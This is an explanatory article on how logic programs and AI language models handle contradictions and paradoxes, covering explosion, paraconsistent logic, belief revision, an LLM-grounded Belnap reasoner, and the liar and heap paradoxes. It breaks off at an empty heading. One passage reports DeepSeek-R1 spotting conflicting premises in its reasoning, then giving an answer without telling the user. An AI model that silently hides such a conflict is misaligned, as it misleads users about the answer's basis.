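# How AI Reasoning Handles Contradictions and Paradoxes, and How It Can Drift from Truth

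## What contradictions and paradoxes do to reasoning

Reasoning draws conclusions from premises, which are statements taken as given. A program that applies rules of logic works this way, and so, more loosely, does an AI language model that works through a problem in English. Either may receive premises that cannot all be true. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A library has 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish. Another premise is that 20% of the books are in German. The task is to work out how many are in Spanish.

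With the first German figure, 10%, there are 25 English books, 5 German and 20 Spanish. With the second, there are 10 German books, which leaves 15 Spanish. Li and colleagues show a model's reply for each answer. In one, the model uses 10%, answers 20, and never mentions the other figure. In the other, it points out the clash, takes the later figure as correct because it comes later, and answers 15. That choice has no basis here, because the researchers insert the clashing premise at a random place, though it is a reasonable guess about how people correct themselves.

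The remaining option is to report the contradiction and leave the question open. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, calls this "diagnostic refusal". The reply should make clear that the question has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a short explanation, and a refusal that ignores the mathematics counts as wrong. Diagnostic refusal is a demanding kind of abstention, which means declining to give the requested answer because the question or its premises do not support one. A model can also answer conditionally, with 20 if the first figure holds and 15 if the second does, and one of the prompts in *FlowEdit* (2026) asks for such a list. The reply of 15 above partly does this because it lets the reader see the choice and reverse it, unlike the reply of 20, which does not mention the choice.

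### Consistency, validity, soundness and truth

A set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true together. The library premises can't all be true together, so they are inconsistent. A contradiction is the narrower case of asserting both a statement and its denial. The library premises lead to a contradiction in one step, because if exactly 20% of the books are in German, then it is not the case that 10% are.

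Whether a statement is true depends on what the world is like. True statements are always consistent with one another, because they all hold in the actual world. But a detailed and perfectly consistent story can still be entirely false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Its example of a valid argument with false premises is that every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. The conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, which is all validity requires. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is also true. Checking the steps of an argument can therefore establish that it is valid, but establishing that it is sound also requires checking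 whether its premises are true.

### From a contradiction to anything at all

The following four premises will serve as the running example.

1. A.
2. If A then B.
3. Not B.
4. C.

A could stand for "the parcel left on Monday", B for "the parcel arrived by Friday" and C for "the sender lives in Lyon". No two of these premises contradict each other. If the post is slow, a parcel that left on Monday might not arrive by Friday. The rule in premise 2 allows a late arrival if the parcel left on another day. But the first three premises cannot all be true, and someone who compares only two at a time will miss the contradiction. Li and colleagues give a similar problem in which Mariah used a quarter of a skein of yarn, a skein has 364 yards, and Mariah used 182 yards. The contradiction appears only after multiplying, because a quarter of 364 is 91.

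Now take any statement D whatever, say "the sender owns a horse". Classical logic, the standard system in mathematics, allows these steps:

5. B. (From 1 and 2.)
6. B or D. (From 5, since an "or" statement is true if either side is.)
7. D. (From 6 and 3: the B side is false, so the D side must be true.)

People take each of these steps every day. Step 7 has the same form as concluding that Elizabeth owns a Saturn because she owns either a Honda or a Saturn and does not own a Honda. But step 6 relies on B being true, step 7 relies on B being false, and the premises supply both. The same steps would prove that the sender does not own a horse. They would also prove "not C", which contradicts the premise about Lyon, even though that premise had nothing to do with the parcel's dates.

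Logicians call this explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every statement. The principle also follows from the definition of validity. If the premises cannot all be true, there is no situation in which they are all true and D is false, so the argument from them to D is valid. But the argument can never be sound, so the derivation gives nobody a reason to believe in the horse.

In *A Taxonomy of C-systems*, Carnielli and Marcos distinguish contradictory theories from trivial ones. A theory is contradictory if some statement and its denial both follow from it, and trivial if every statement follows from it. In classical logic, every contradictory theory is trivial because a contradiction entails every statement, a principle called explosion. Paraconsistent logics reject this principle, so a theory can be contradictory without being trivial.

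According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, revised April 2026), apparently nobody in antiquity endorsed explosion. William of Soissons found the argument above in the twelfth century, and explosion became the standard view only towards the end of the nineteenth, when logic took mathematical form. Scientists do not reason by it. Bohr's theory of the atom held that an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which require an orbiting electron to radiate. Physicists did not infer every possible claim about electrons from this contradiction.

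Language models don't derive every conclusion from a contradiction. Classical logic can prove from the library premises that there are 37 Spanish books just as it can prove that there are 20, while the models in the example answered 20 and 15. This is worse in one respect, because users will soon find out that a program that proves everything is useless, but they can't tell from a single plausible number that the premises behind it conflict.

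### Four cases that look alike

Inconsistent premises are easy to confuse with other defects in a question. Small changes to the library problem produce each of them.

| Case | Library version | Can the premises all be true together? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises contradict each other | 10% of the books are in German, and 20% are | No | A correction to one of the premises |
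| Premises contradict known facts | The Library of Congress has 50 books, 10% of them in German | Yes, but they are not all true | Evidence from outside the problem |
| A premise is missing | No figure for German books | Yes, with anywhere from 0 to 25 Spanish books | The missing figure |
| Paradox | One catalogue lists exactly those catalogues that do not list themselves | No, though each assumption looks acceptable | Giving up an assumption, often after a dispute over which |

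A consistency test catches the first case without any facts about libraries. It misses the second because the idea of a Library of Congress with 50 books is consistent, and the reasoning from there to 20 Spanish books is valid. It also misses the third, because 3 Spanish books fit the premises as well as 20 do.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) separates questions into those that break a formal rule, such as division by zero, those whose answer the evidence leaves open, and those that assume a false fact. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tests missing and conflicting premises together in one benchmark of 274 problems. That makes sense if the aim is to teach a model not to answer blindly, but the overall score then mixes failures to notice missing premises with failures to notice conflicting ones.

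Unlike other contradictions, a paradox can arise without anyone making a mistake. It starts from assumptions that look acceptable and leads, by steps that look acceptable, to a contradiction or an absurd result. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) uses two old examples. In the first, a village barber shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. If he shaves himself, then he does not, and if he does not, then he does. The usual solution is to conclude that no such barber exists. The second example, "This sentence is false," is harder to resolve because the sentence does exist.

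Lee asked Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labeled 58 of them paradoxical, including half of the 24 plain contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. The model seems to have been better at detecting that something was odd than at identifying the problem. The test covered one small model and only 17 underlying cases, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current systems, but it does show that AI models, like human readers, can confuse these categories. The Library of Congress case would count as coherent under Lee's definitions, which require only that the situation be consistent, so a false statement may be internally coherent, as Lee notes.

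### How a language model writes out its reasoning

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their illustration assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and spreads the rest over other words. To generate text, the program picks a word, adds it to the context and predicts again. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, is generated the same way, so each step becomes part of the context for the next. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such chains by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. Developers now train models to write them by default, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain before answering.

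Nothing in that loop compares the premises with one another. Once the model has written that 10% of 50 books is 5, a likely continuation is a subtraction that ends in 20, and the sentence with the other figure is only more context. The training signal has the same limitation, since it rewards the model for predicting the words that came next in real text. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that this may teach a model that "alcohol" fits the end of "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but it does not directly teach that "alcohol" becomes a bad ending when the "not" is removed. They tested twelve models that had gone through only this first stage of training, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The models were supposed to treat a word as a plausible ending for exactly one of two sentences, the original or its negation.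 They did this better than chance on only 16% to 23% of the examples. The test covered only single words and did not measure what later training adds.

Language models can notice contradictions. People often point out contradictions in writing, so a sentence that does so can be a likely continuation, and the library reply that ended in 15 contains one. Later training can encourage or suppress this habit. Li and colleagues suspect that present training mostly favors complete answers to well-formed problems. Their yarn problem may be an example. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote in its chain of thought that the two figures for Mariah's yarn contradict each other. It then settled on 182 yards, added the grandmother's half skein and answered 364, without telling the user about the conflict. More recently, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, a November 2026 study of open-weight models,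 found that some could follow long chains of premises but failed when one premise contradicted the rest.

### The two questions

When a system encounters a contradiction, it might derive every statement from it, accept one side without saying so, or report that something is wrong, depending on how people built and trained it.

There is good reason to hope that removing contradictions brings a system closer to the truth, but consistency doesn't guarantee truth. The logician Alfred Tarski, whom Carnielli and Marcos quote, held that the real objection to an inconsistent theory is that it must contain false sentences, though some paraconsistent logicians dispute even this. Carnielli and Marcos imagine an investigator who asks two people whether Dick lives in Arizona. If one says yes and the other says no, the investigator can be sure that one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may both be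 right or both be wrong.

Repairing a contradiction can make matters worse. Suppose the parcel actually left on Tuesday and arrived the following Monday. Of the three conflicting premises, only A, "the parcel left on Monday", is false. If a system restores consistency by deleting "not B", it removes a true premise, keeps the false one, and infers that the parcel arrived by Friday. It now holds two false beliefs about the parcel instead of one, with no contradiction to reveal them.

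## How logic-based systems contain a contradiction

People who assemble databases from several sources should expect contradictions, which Carnielli and Marcos regard as normal in such work. Cleaning the data first helps, but it can't remove every problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no general algorithm recognizes every logical falsehood. A program that reasons from such data therefore needs a way to stop one bad entry from spoiling every answer. It can either keep the conflicting statements and limit what it infers from them, or discard some of them.

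The parcel example can test both approaches. Its premises are A (the parcel left on Monday), "if A then B" (where B means the parcel arrived by Friday), "not B" and C (the sender lives in Lyon). Classical logic also proves D (the sender owns a horse) from these premises. A useful method should block D but keep C.

### Allowing a statement to be both true and false

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap described a computer that answers questions using reports from several sources. It gives each simple statement one of four values.

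| Value | Does any source assert it? | Does any source deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| False | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

If the courier reports that the parcel arrived on Thursday and the recipient reports that it didn't, B gets the value "both". The value describes the conflicting reports, since the parcel itself either arrived on Thursday or didn't.

The value of a longer statement depends on the values of its parts. "Not B" counts as asserted if B counts as denied, and as denied if B counts as asserted, so when B is both, "not B" is also both. "B or D" counts as asserted if at least one side counts as asserted, and as denied only if both sides count as denied. An inference is valid if the conclusion is true or both whenever all the premises are true or both. TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a reference page for people who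 test theorem provers, lists true and both as the "designated" values, meaning those that a valid inference must preserve.

*The logic of paradox* (Priest, 1979) uses three values, leaving out "neither". In this logic, "A or not A" always holds, while in Belnap's scheme it has the value "neither" if no source mentions A. Philosophers often associate the Logic of Paradox with the view that some contradictions really are true, but people can use its tables without accepting that view, because the values can also record what a person or database is committed to.

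A single assignment of values blocks the horse in both logics. Let A be both, B false only, C true and D false only. The premises then come out as follows:

- A is both, so it is at least true.
- "If A then B" means "not A or B" in classical logic. "Not A" is both and B is false, so the whole statement is both.
- "Not B" is true.
- C is true.

All four premises are at least true and D is false, so D does not follow.

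The same assignment also invalidates modus ponens, the inference from A and "if A then B" to B, which people use constantly. A and "if A then B" are each at least true, but B is false. Modus ponens fails because it has the same form as the last step of the argument for the horse. Going from A and "not A or B" to B eliminates one side of an "or" statement, just as going from "not B" and "B or D" to D does. As long as "if A then B" means "not A or B", a logic can't block one of these inferences and keep the other.

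Losing modus ponens affects even statements that have nothing to do with the contradiction. Suppose the database records that the sender lives in Lyon and contains the rule that if the sender lives in Lyon, the sender lives in France. Nothing in the database contradicts the sender's address. The Logic of Paradox still doesn't allow the conclusion that the sender lives in France, because it leaves open that "the sender lives in Lyon" is both true and false. It allows only the weaker conclusion that either the sender lives in France or "the sender lives in Lyon" is both true and false. Beall (2013), in *Free of Detachment*, describes the loss of modus ponens as a longstanding and very common objection to theories on which some statements are both true and false, and sets out to answer it.

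For the parcel, the Logic of Paradox returns the four premises and the conclusion that there is a contradiction about either the departure or the arrival. It doesn't locate the contradiction more precisely.

Other paraconsistent logics recover some of the lost inferences. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, treat statements as consistent until a contradiction shows otherwise. A program using one could infer that the sender lives in France and keep that conclusion. It could also infer B from the parcel's departure, but would have to withdraw B after finding "not B". The logics that Carnielli and Marcos study add a symbol that marks a statement as consistent, and someone has to decide which statements to mark. Classical reasoning applies in full to marked statements, so a contradiction in one of them still causes explosion.

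### Reasoning from the consistent parts

In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed keeping classical logic but applying it only to consistent groups of premises. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent group that would become inconsistent if any of the remaining premises were added. The parcel example has three maximal consistent subsets.

| Premises in the subset | Premise left out | What follows about the parcel |
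|---|---|---|
| A; if A then B; C | Not B | It left on Monday and arrived by Friday |
| A; not B; C | If A then B | It left on Monday and did not arrive by Friday |
| If A then B; not B; C | A | It did not leave on Monday and did not arrive by Friday |

Bold inference, the version the encyclopedia describes, accepts anything that follows from at least one subset. It accepts B because of the first subset and "not B" because of the other two. It never accepts "B and not B", because no single subset implies it, and it never reaches the conclusion about the horse. But a user who asks whether the parcel arrived by Friday gets both "yes" and "no" as answers.

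Cautious inference accepts only what follows from every subset. It accepts C because C belongs to all three, but it does not accept B, since two of the subsets imply the opposite. It still accepts that the parcel left on Monday or did not arrive by Friday, so the parcel can't have left on another day and arrived by Friday.

That exclusion depends on an assumption about how many reports are wrong. For the parcel to leave on another day and still arrive by Friday, both A and "not B" would have to be false, and a maximal subset never leaves out two premises when leaving out one would be enough. If the parcel left on Tuesday and arrived on Thursday, the cautious conclusion is false. C could also be false, for example if the sender lives in Nice. The method keeps C because nothing in the database conflicts with it.

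The method also takes much more computation as contradictions accumulate. Ten unrelated parcels with the same problem would produce 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, maximal consistent subsets. The results depend, too, on how someone groups the premises into entries. If one entry reads "the parcel did not arrive by Friday and the sender lives in Lyon", the subset that leaves out this entry loses the address too, so C no longer follows by cautious inference.

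Splitting contradictory claims into separate, consistent parts can be more useful if some results pass between the parts. In Leibniz's calculus, finding the slope of x² meant taking a tiny change dx and computing ((x + dx)² − x²)/dx, which gives 2x + dx. The division requires that dx is not zero. Mathematicians then dropped dx as if it were zero, which left the correct answer, 2x. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest model this reasoning with a method called "chunk and permeate". In one chunk, dx is not zero. Only the result 2x + dx passes to the other chunk, where dx is zero. Neither chunk contains a contradiction, but someone has to choose which results may pass, and a bad choice would bring the contradiction back.

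### Recording the reasons for each conclusion

Truth maintenance deals with contradictions by tracking where each conclusion came from. Jon Doyle introduced the idea in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT, according to McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990). One part of the program, the problem solver, draws inferences, and a separate module, the truth maintenance system, records each inference with the statements that justify it.

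Doyle's kind of system marks every statement as "in", meaning currently believed, or "out". Suppose all four parcel premises are in and the program may retract any of them. The problem solver infers B, and the module records that A and the delivery rule justify it. When the solver reports the clash between B and "not B", the module traces the justifications back to A, the rule and "not B". C played no part in the clash, so it stays in. The program then marks one of the other three premises as out. If it chooses A, B goes out too, because B has lost its only justification.

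A system of this kind has to keep everything that is currently in consistent. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed that requirement by labeling each statement with the sets of assumptions it depends on. If the four parcel premises are the assumptions, the labels are these:

| Statement | Assumptions it depends on |
|---|---|
| A | A |
| B | A; if A then B |
| Not B | Not B |
| C | C |
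| B or D | A; if A then B |
| D | No consistent set |

B and "not B" together depend on A, the rule and "not B", so the system records those three assumptions as a "nogood", meaning they can't all hold. Deriving D would take the same three assumptions, so D gets an empty label. Each step of the argument for the horse, including modus ponens, remains available, but the system doesn't accept a conclusion that depends on a nogood. B and "not B" can both stay in the database because their labels show that they belong to different contexts.

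De Kleer explains that earlier systems required consistency because working out which statements a contradiction affected took a lot of computation. With labels, the program only has to check whether one set contains another. The records also prevent repeated work. In de Kleer's artificial puzzle, each of three variables can be 0 or 1, and each value requires the program to compute an enormous factorial. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 factorials. Ordinary backtracking, which undoes the latest choice first, takes 14. Eight of those repeat earlier calculations, so a program that keeps its results needs only six, one for each value of each variable.

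This method can require a lot of bookkeeping, because a statement may have many independent justifications and the number of assumption sets in its label can grow exponentially. The module also finds only contradictions that the problem solver has derived. If the solver never applies the delivery rule to the parcel, B never appears in the database, and A, the rule and "not B" remain there together without any warning.

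### Choosing what to give up

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard theory of belief revision in 1985. Suppose someone believes A, the delivery rule and C, and therefore B. A neighbor then reports that the parcel didn't arrive by Friday. The theory distinguishes three operations.

Expansion adds a new belief and everything that follows, without removing anything. Adding "not B" this way produces a contradiction. Contraction removes a belief and enough of the others to stop it from following again. Deleting B alone is not enough, because A and the rule still imply it, so one of those two must also be removed. Revision adds a new belief and removes enough old ones to avoid a contradiction. A standard way to define revision by "not B" is as contraction by B followed by expansion with "not B". The result contains "not B", C and either A or the rule.

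A priority ordering determines whether the reviser keeps A or the rule. If the rule comes from a reliable timetable and A from the sender's vague memory, the rule ranks higher and the reviser drops A. The remaining beliefs then imply that the parcel did not leave on Monday. If A comes from a clear postmark and the rule from an advertisement, the reviser drops the rule. If neither ranks higher, a cautious reviser can drop both, which avoids an arbitrary choice but loses more information.

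Logic doesn't supply the ordering. Each pair of premises in the conflict implies that the third is false:

- A and the rule imply B, so "not B" is false.
- A and "not B" imply that the rule is false.
- The rule and "not B" imply that A is false.

There is an equally valid argument against each premise. Deciding which premise to reject takes information about the premises, such as who reported them, when, and how often that source has been wrong. Standard revision settles part of this in advance by always accepting the new information. The library reply followed the same policy when it used the 20% figure because it came later.

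De Kleer describes a program that gets the extra information from measurements. The program, LOCAL, troubleshoots electronic circuits. It starts by assuming that every component works and predicts what the circuit should do. If a measurement is right and contradicts a prediction, at least one component behind that prediction must be faulty. Logic narrows down which components could be faulty, and the best next measurement is the one that would provide the most information about them. In the parcel example, a tracking record could provide the extra information.

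A bad ordering can lead a program to make the wrong repair, as in the earlier case of the parcel that actually left on Tuesday. A program that ranks the sender's memory above the timetable will keep the false date and throw out a true rule.

The theory is also much better at preventing contradictions than at dealing with existing ones. It uses classical logic and treats a person's beliefs as including everything that follows from them. Inconsistent beliefs therefore include every statement, and nothing distinguishes the parcel's conflicting dates from any other contradiction. Yet inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable. The encyclopedia gives the example of an author who has good evidence for each claim in a book but also believes that at least one is false, because most books contain errors. It argues that belief revision should be able to work with such beliefs, and that a paraconsistent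 logic might provide a better basis.

### A Belnap computer that asks a language model

In all these methods, people or databases supply the basic statements. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a version of Belnap's computer that gets a verdict on each atomic statement from a language model. An atomic statement is one without "and", "or", "not" or an "if" rule inside it.

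It prompts the model twice about each statement. One prompt asks the model to verify the statement and end its reply with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". The other asks the model to refute it and end with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". Together, the two replies give one of Belnap's four values. A statement counts as true if the model can only verify it, false if the model can only refute it, both if the model can do both, and neither if it can do neither. The researchers call "both" a glut and "neither" a gap. In their example of a gap, the model can neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America took place in 1492, because there are different views about who discovered it.

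A reply also counts as undefined if it contains none of the required phrases, but this never happened in the 14,400 calls behind the main results. The program can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. It then stores the result permanently, so a statement's value doesn't change during a proof.

A paraconsistent reasoner then takes over. It uses a version of Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment. Its rules have the form "every P is a Q", and such a rule counts as true only if everything verified as a P is also verified as a Q. Modus ponens therefore works for these rules, unlike in the Logic of Paradox. The argument for the horse still fails. B doesn't even imply "B or D" in this logic, because D might be undefined, and an undefined part makes the whole statement undefined.

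Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoner remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values. A proof system is sound if everything it proves from some premises follows from them, and complete if it can prove everything that follows. The premises don't have to be true, as they do in a sound argument.

The proof starts from the model's stored replies, which give each atomic statement a fixed pair of values, as an ordinary interpretation of the logic does. Conversely, anyone can store the values of an ordinary interpretation without calling the model. The two kinds of interpretation therefore make the same inferences valid, so the earlier proofs of soundness and completeness for this logic still apply. The argument requires the stored values to stay fixed, and the researchers also assume that the program puts each formula to the model faithfully. The stored values don't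 have to be correct, and the theorems would hold even if those values were random.

To test whether the values are correct, the researchers took 400 question-and-answer pairs each from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual ones. Half the proposed answers were right. Three larger ("flagship") models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three smaller ("distilled") models judged the answers. For comparison, the same models judged each answer with a single prompt that asked for true or false.

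The table gives macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights right and wrong answers equally and has a maximum of 1. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the two-prompt method gave a definite verdict instead of a glut or a gap. The single prompt always gave a verdict.

| Benchmark and models | Macro-F1, one prompt | Macro-F1, two prompts | Coverage, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
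| GPQA, smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

Asking twice raised the score by about 0.06 on average but left over 40% of the pairs without a verdict. It also used about twice as many tokens and took 2.5 to 3 times as long. However, the single-prompt score includes the hard questions that the two-prompt method skipped, so the improvement doesn't show that the model judged any particular question better. A fairer test would score both methods on the questions that both answered, or let the single-prompt judge skip the same number. Abstaining is still valuable where a wrong verdict does more harm than a missing one, as in medicine, which is the use the researchers have in mind. But even at the best score, 0.736, many definite verdicts are wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably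 do better.

The larger models both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers (gluts) and did neither for about 11% (gaps). The researchers interpret a glut as a real inconsistency in what the model has learned, but the prompts may be part of the explanation. In one version, the researchers tell the model that its goal in verifying an answer is "not to find fault", and they tell it to build a case that the answer is wrong when refuting it. A model that follows instructions well might argue both sides of a question even if it has no contradictory beliefs about it. The rates also varied by developer. On SimpleQA with this version of the prompts, GPT models produced gluts 59% of the time and almost no gaps, while Claude models produced 19.6% gluts and 30.4% gaps. This difference could reflect how each company trains its models to respond to such requests as much as what the models know.

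Allen and colleagues also tried the whole system on a small database about medicines. They entered 28 rules and 200 statements about particular drugs, and deliberately made some of the rules false. One false rule was that every benzodiazepine is nonaddictive. Valium is a benzodiazepine, so the reasoner inferred that it is nonaddictive. GPT-4o could not verify this conclusion and refuted it. The program kept the inferred statement, recorded the refutation beside it and reported a glut. This glut was a conflict between the database and the model, not between two replies from the model.

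The reasoner inferred 712 statements, and the program found 92 gluts. These included all 25 conclusions that an opioid was nonaddictive, which came from one false rule, and 11 conclusions that a beta-blocker was safe for people with asthma, which came from another. The other conclusions remained usable. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. The first round of logical inference took six thousandths of a second.

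A consistency check on the database alone could have missed the false rule about benzodiazepines, just as it would miss a claim that the Library of Congress has 50 books. The program found the error by comparing the rule's consequences with a second source, so the method depends on that source being accurate. If GPT-4o had wrongly refuted a true statement about a drug, the program would have reported a conflict that wasn't there. If it had wrongly verified that Valium is nonaddictive, the program would have found no conflict, stored the mistake, and reused it in every later proof. The researchers acknowledge that wrong definite verdicts lead to wrong conclusions, as false entries do in any database, and leave measuring how often this happens to future work.

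## Paradoxes and how language models handle them

Resolving a paradox means giving up an assumption that looked acceptable, and the choice of assumption depends on the paradox.

### The barber and the heap

The barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves is the easiest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* explains that the argument against his existence works for any relation, including shaving. It is a theorem of pure logic that nothing can stand in a relation to exactly those things that do not stand in that relation to themselves. A catalogue that lists exactly the catalogues that do not list themselves is impossible for the same reason. It is easy to accept that the barber does not exist, because the story was the only reason to believe in him. It was harder to accept that Bertrand Russell's set of all sets that are not members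 of themselves does not exist, because logicians had taken for granted that every description defines a set.

The heap paradox starts from the assumptions that a million grains of sand form a heap and that removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap. Applying the second assumption 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

The rule looks like the assumption to drop, although in classical logic, if it is false, some exact number of grains forms a heap while one grain fewer does not. Nobody can say what that number is. "Heap" is vague, meaning it has borderline cases. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (2026), which uses the puzzle's Greek name, describes the passage from one side of a vague word to the other as crossing no boundary.

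One treatment of the heap paradox lets statements be partly true. In *Predicate and Set Bundles in Multi-valued Logic* (2026), "n grains are a heap" becomes less true as n gets smaller. If its truth fell evenly from 1 to 0, removing each grain would lower it by about a millionth, which is too little to notice, but it would still reach 0. The paper's solution still includes a number at which the statement becomes completely false, which is also a sharp boundary.

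*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) describes another treatment, supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine proposed in 1975. It counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. A million grains are then a heap and one grain is not. It is also true that there is a boundary somewhere, though it is not true of any particular number that the boundary lies there.

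People can talk about heaps without resolving the heap paradox. In *Paradox and Theoretical Viability*, Liao argues that many paradoxes are harmless in this way, and gives the example of old evidence. When a new theory explains a fact that scientists already knew, the fact seems to support the theory. But the standard rule for updating probabilities divides the probability that the theory and the fact are both true by the probability of the fact. A known fact has probability 1, so the theory's probability doesn't change. Liao's answer is that updating beliefs and judging explanations are different tasks, and scientists can continue to do both. Liao considers the liar paradox more serious because it leaves no stable way to assign truth values, although everyday reasoning about other subjects still works.

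### The liar

Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Either L is true or it isn't. If L is true, then L is not true, because that is what L means. If L is not true, then things are as L describes them, so L is true. Either way, L is both true and not true.

The more familiar version, "This sentence is false", seems easy to solve by saying that the sentence is neither true nor false. That doesn't work for L, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true.

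According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011, revised July 2026), the argument requires that L exists, that every sentence is either true or not true, and that people can infer "A is true" from A, and A from "A is true". Every other statement then follows by explosion.

Unlike the barber, L plainly exists. Banning sentences that refer to themselves would be too strict, because "This sentence has five words" is harmless and true. It also wouldn't prevent every paradox. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, gives an example from Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Normally a fact-checker could settle both. But suppose that Jones says nothing else about Watergate and that exactly half of Nixon's other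 assertions about it are true. Whether most of Nixon's assertions are true then depends on his remark about Jones. If the remark is true, most of Nixon's assertions are true, so Jones is wrong and the remark is false. If it is false, most of them are false, so Jones is right and the remark is true.

Neither man needs to know this has happened. Kripke concludes that no test of a sentence's wording or meaning can filter out paradoxes in advance, because the facts can make an ordinary sentence paradoxical.

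### Tarski's levels

Tarski's solution was to divide language into levels. The bottom level contains sentences such as "Snow is white" and has no word for truth. The second level adds a word, "true-1", that applies only to sentences in the bottom level. The third level adds "true-2" for sentences in the first two levels, and so on.

The closest sentence to the liar is now "This sentence is not true-1". It contains "true-1", so it doesn't belong to the bottom level, and "true-1" doesn't apply to it. The sentence is therefore correct, which makes it true-2 but not true-1, and this is not a contradiction.

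Some ordinary statements can't be assigned a level in Tarski's hierarchy. In another of Kripke's examples, Nixon's former lawyer John Dean says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other. Yet people can often work out who is right. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon said about it was also false, Dean's statement is true. The problem matters less for formal languages, Tarski's main concern, because their designers can assign the levels.

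### Kripke's stages

Kripke keeps a single word "true" and defines it in stages. At the start, "true" is undefined for every sentence. At each stage, a sentence gets a value if the facts and the values from the previous stage are enough to determine one. "Not A" has no value as long as A has none. "A or B" is true if either side is true, even if the other has no value, and false only when both are false.

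| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | True | True | True | True |
| "Snow is white" is true | None | True | True | True |
| It is true that "Snow is white" is true | None | None | True | True |
| L: "L is not true" | None | None | None | None |

"Snow is white" gets its value at stage 0 from the color of snow. At stage 1, "true" applies to every sentence that was true at stage 0, so "'Snow is white' is true" also gets a value. L has no value at stage 0 because "true" is still undefined for it. At stage 1, "true" is defined only for sentences that had a value at stage 0, so L still has no value, and the same happens at every later stage.

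Later stages add values but never change existing ones. Since the language has a fixed set of sentences, the process must eventually stop adding values, although this may take infinitely many stages. Kripke calls the result a fixed point, and a sentence is "grounded" if it has a value at this fixed point. Dean's and Nixon's statements can be grounded. Suppose Dean has also said something true that doesn't involve truth. That other statement gets its value at stage 0, which makes Nixon's statement false at stage 1, and Dean's original statement can become true at stage 2.

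"This sentence is true" never gets a truth value in this process either. But it isn't paradoxical, because we can stipulate at the start that it is true, or that it is false, and still complete the construction consistently. Neither stipulation works for the liar. Kripke therefore calls a sentence paradoxical only if it has no truth value at any fixed point.

The drawback is that the language can't express this solution. L isn't one of the true sentences, so it seems right to say that L is not true. But "L is not true" is L itself, which has no truth value. Describing the liar's status therefore requires a richer language, much as in Tarski's hierarchy.

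### Accepting both

Priest accepts the argument about L and concludes that L is both true and not true. In the Logic of Paradox, described earlier, this contradiction does not imply every other statement. With this approach, Priest needs only one word for truth and can state his verdict on L within his own theory.

It has trouble with a relative of the liar called Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose the sentence is true. Then, by modus ponens, 1 = 0. This shows that if the sentence is true, then 1 = 0. That is what the sentence means, so it is true. By modus ponens again, 1 = 0. The argument never uses "not", and it reaches an absurd result without going through a contradiction.

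The Logic of Paradox blocks this proof only because it has already given up modus ponens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when "if" does allow modus ponens, the Curry sentence can't be both true and false in the way the liar is. Anyone who adds a stronger "if" to recover everyday reasoning therefore needs a separate solution to Curry's paradox.

### Testing language models on paradoxes

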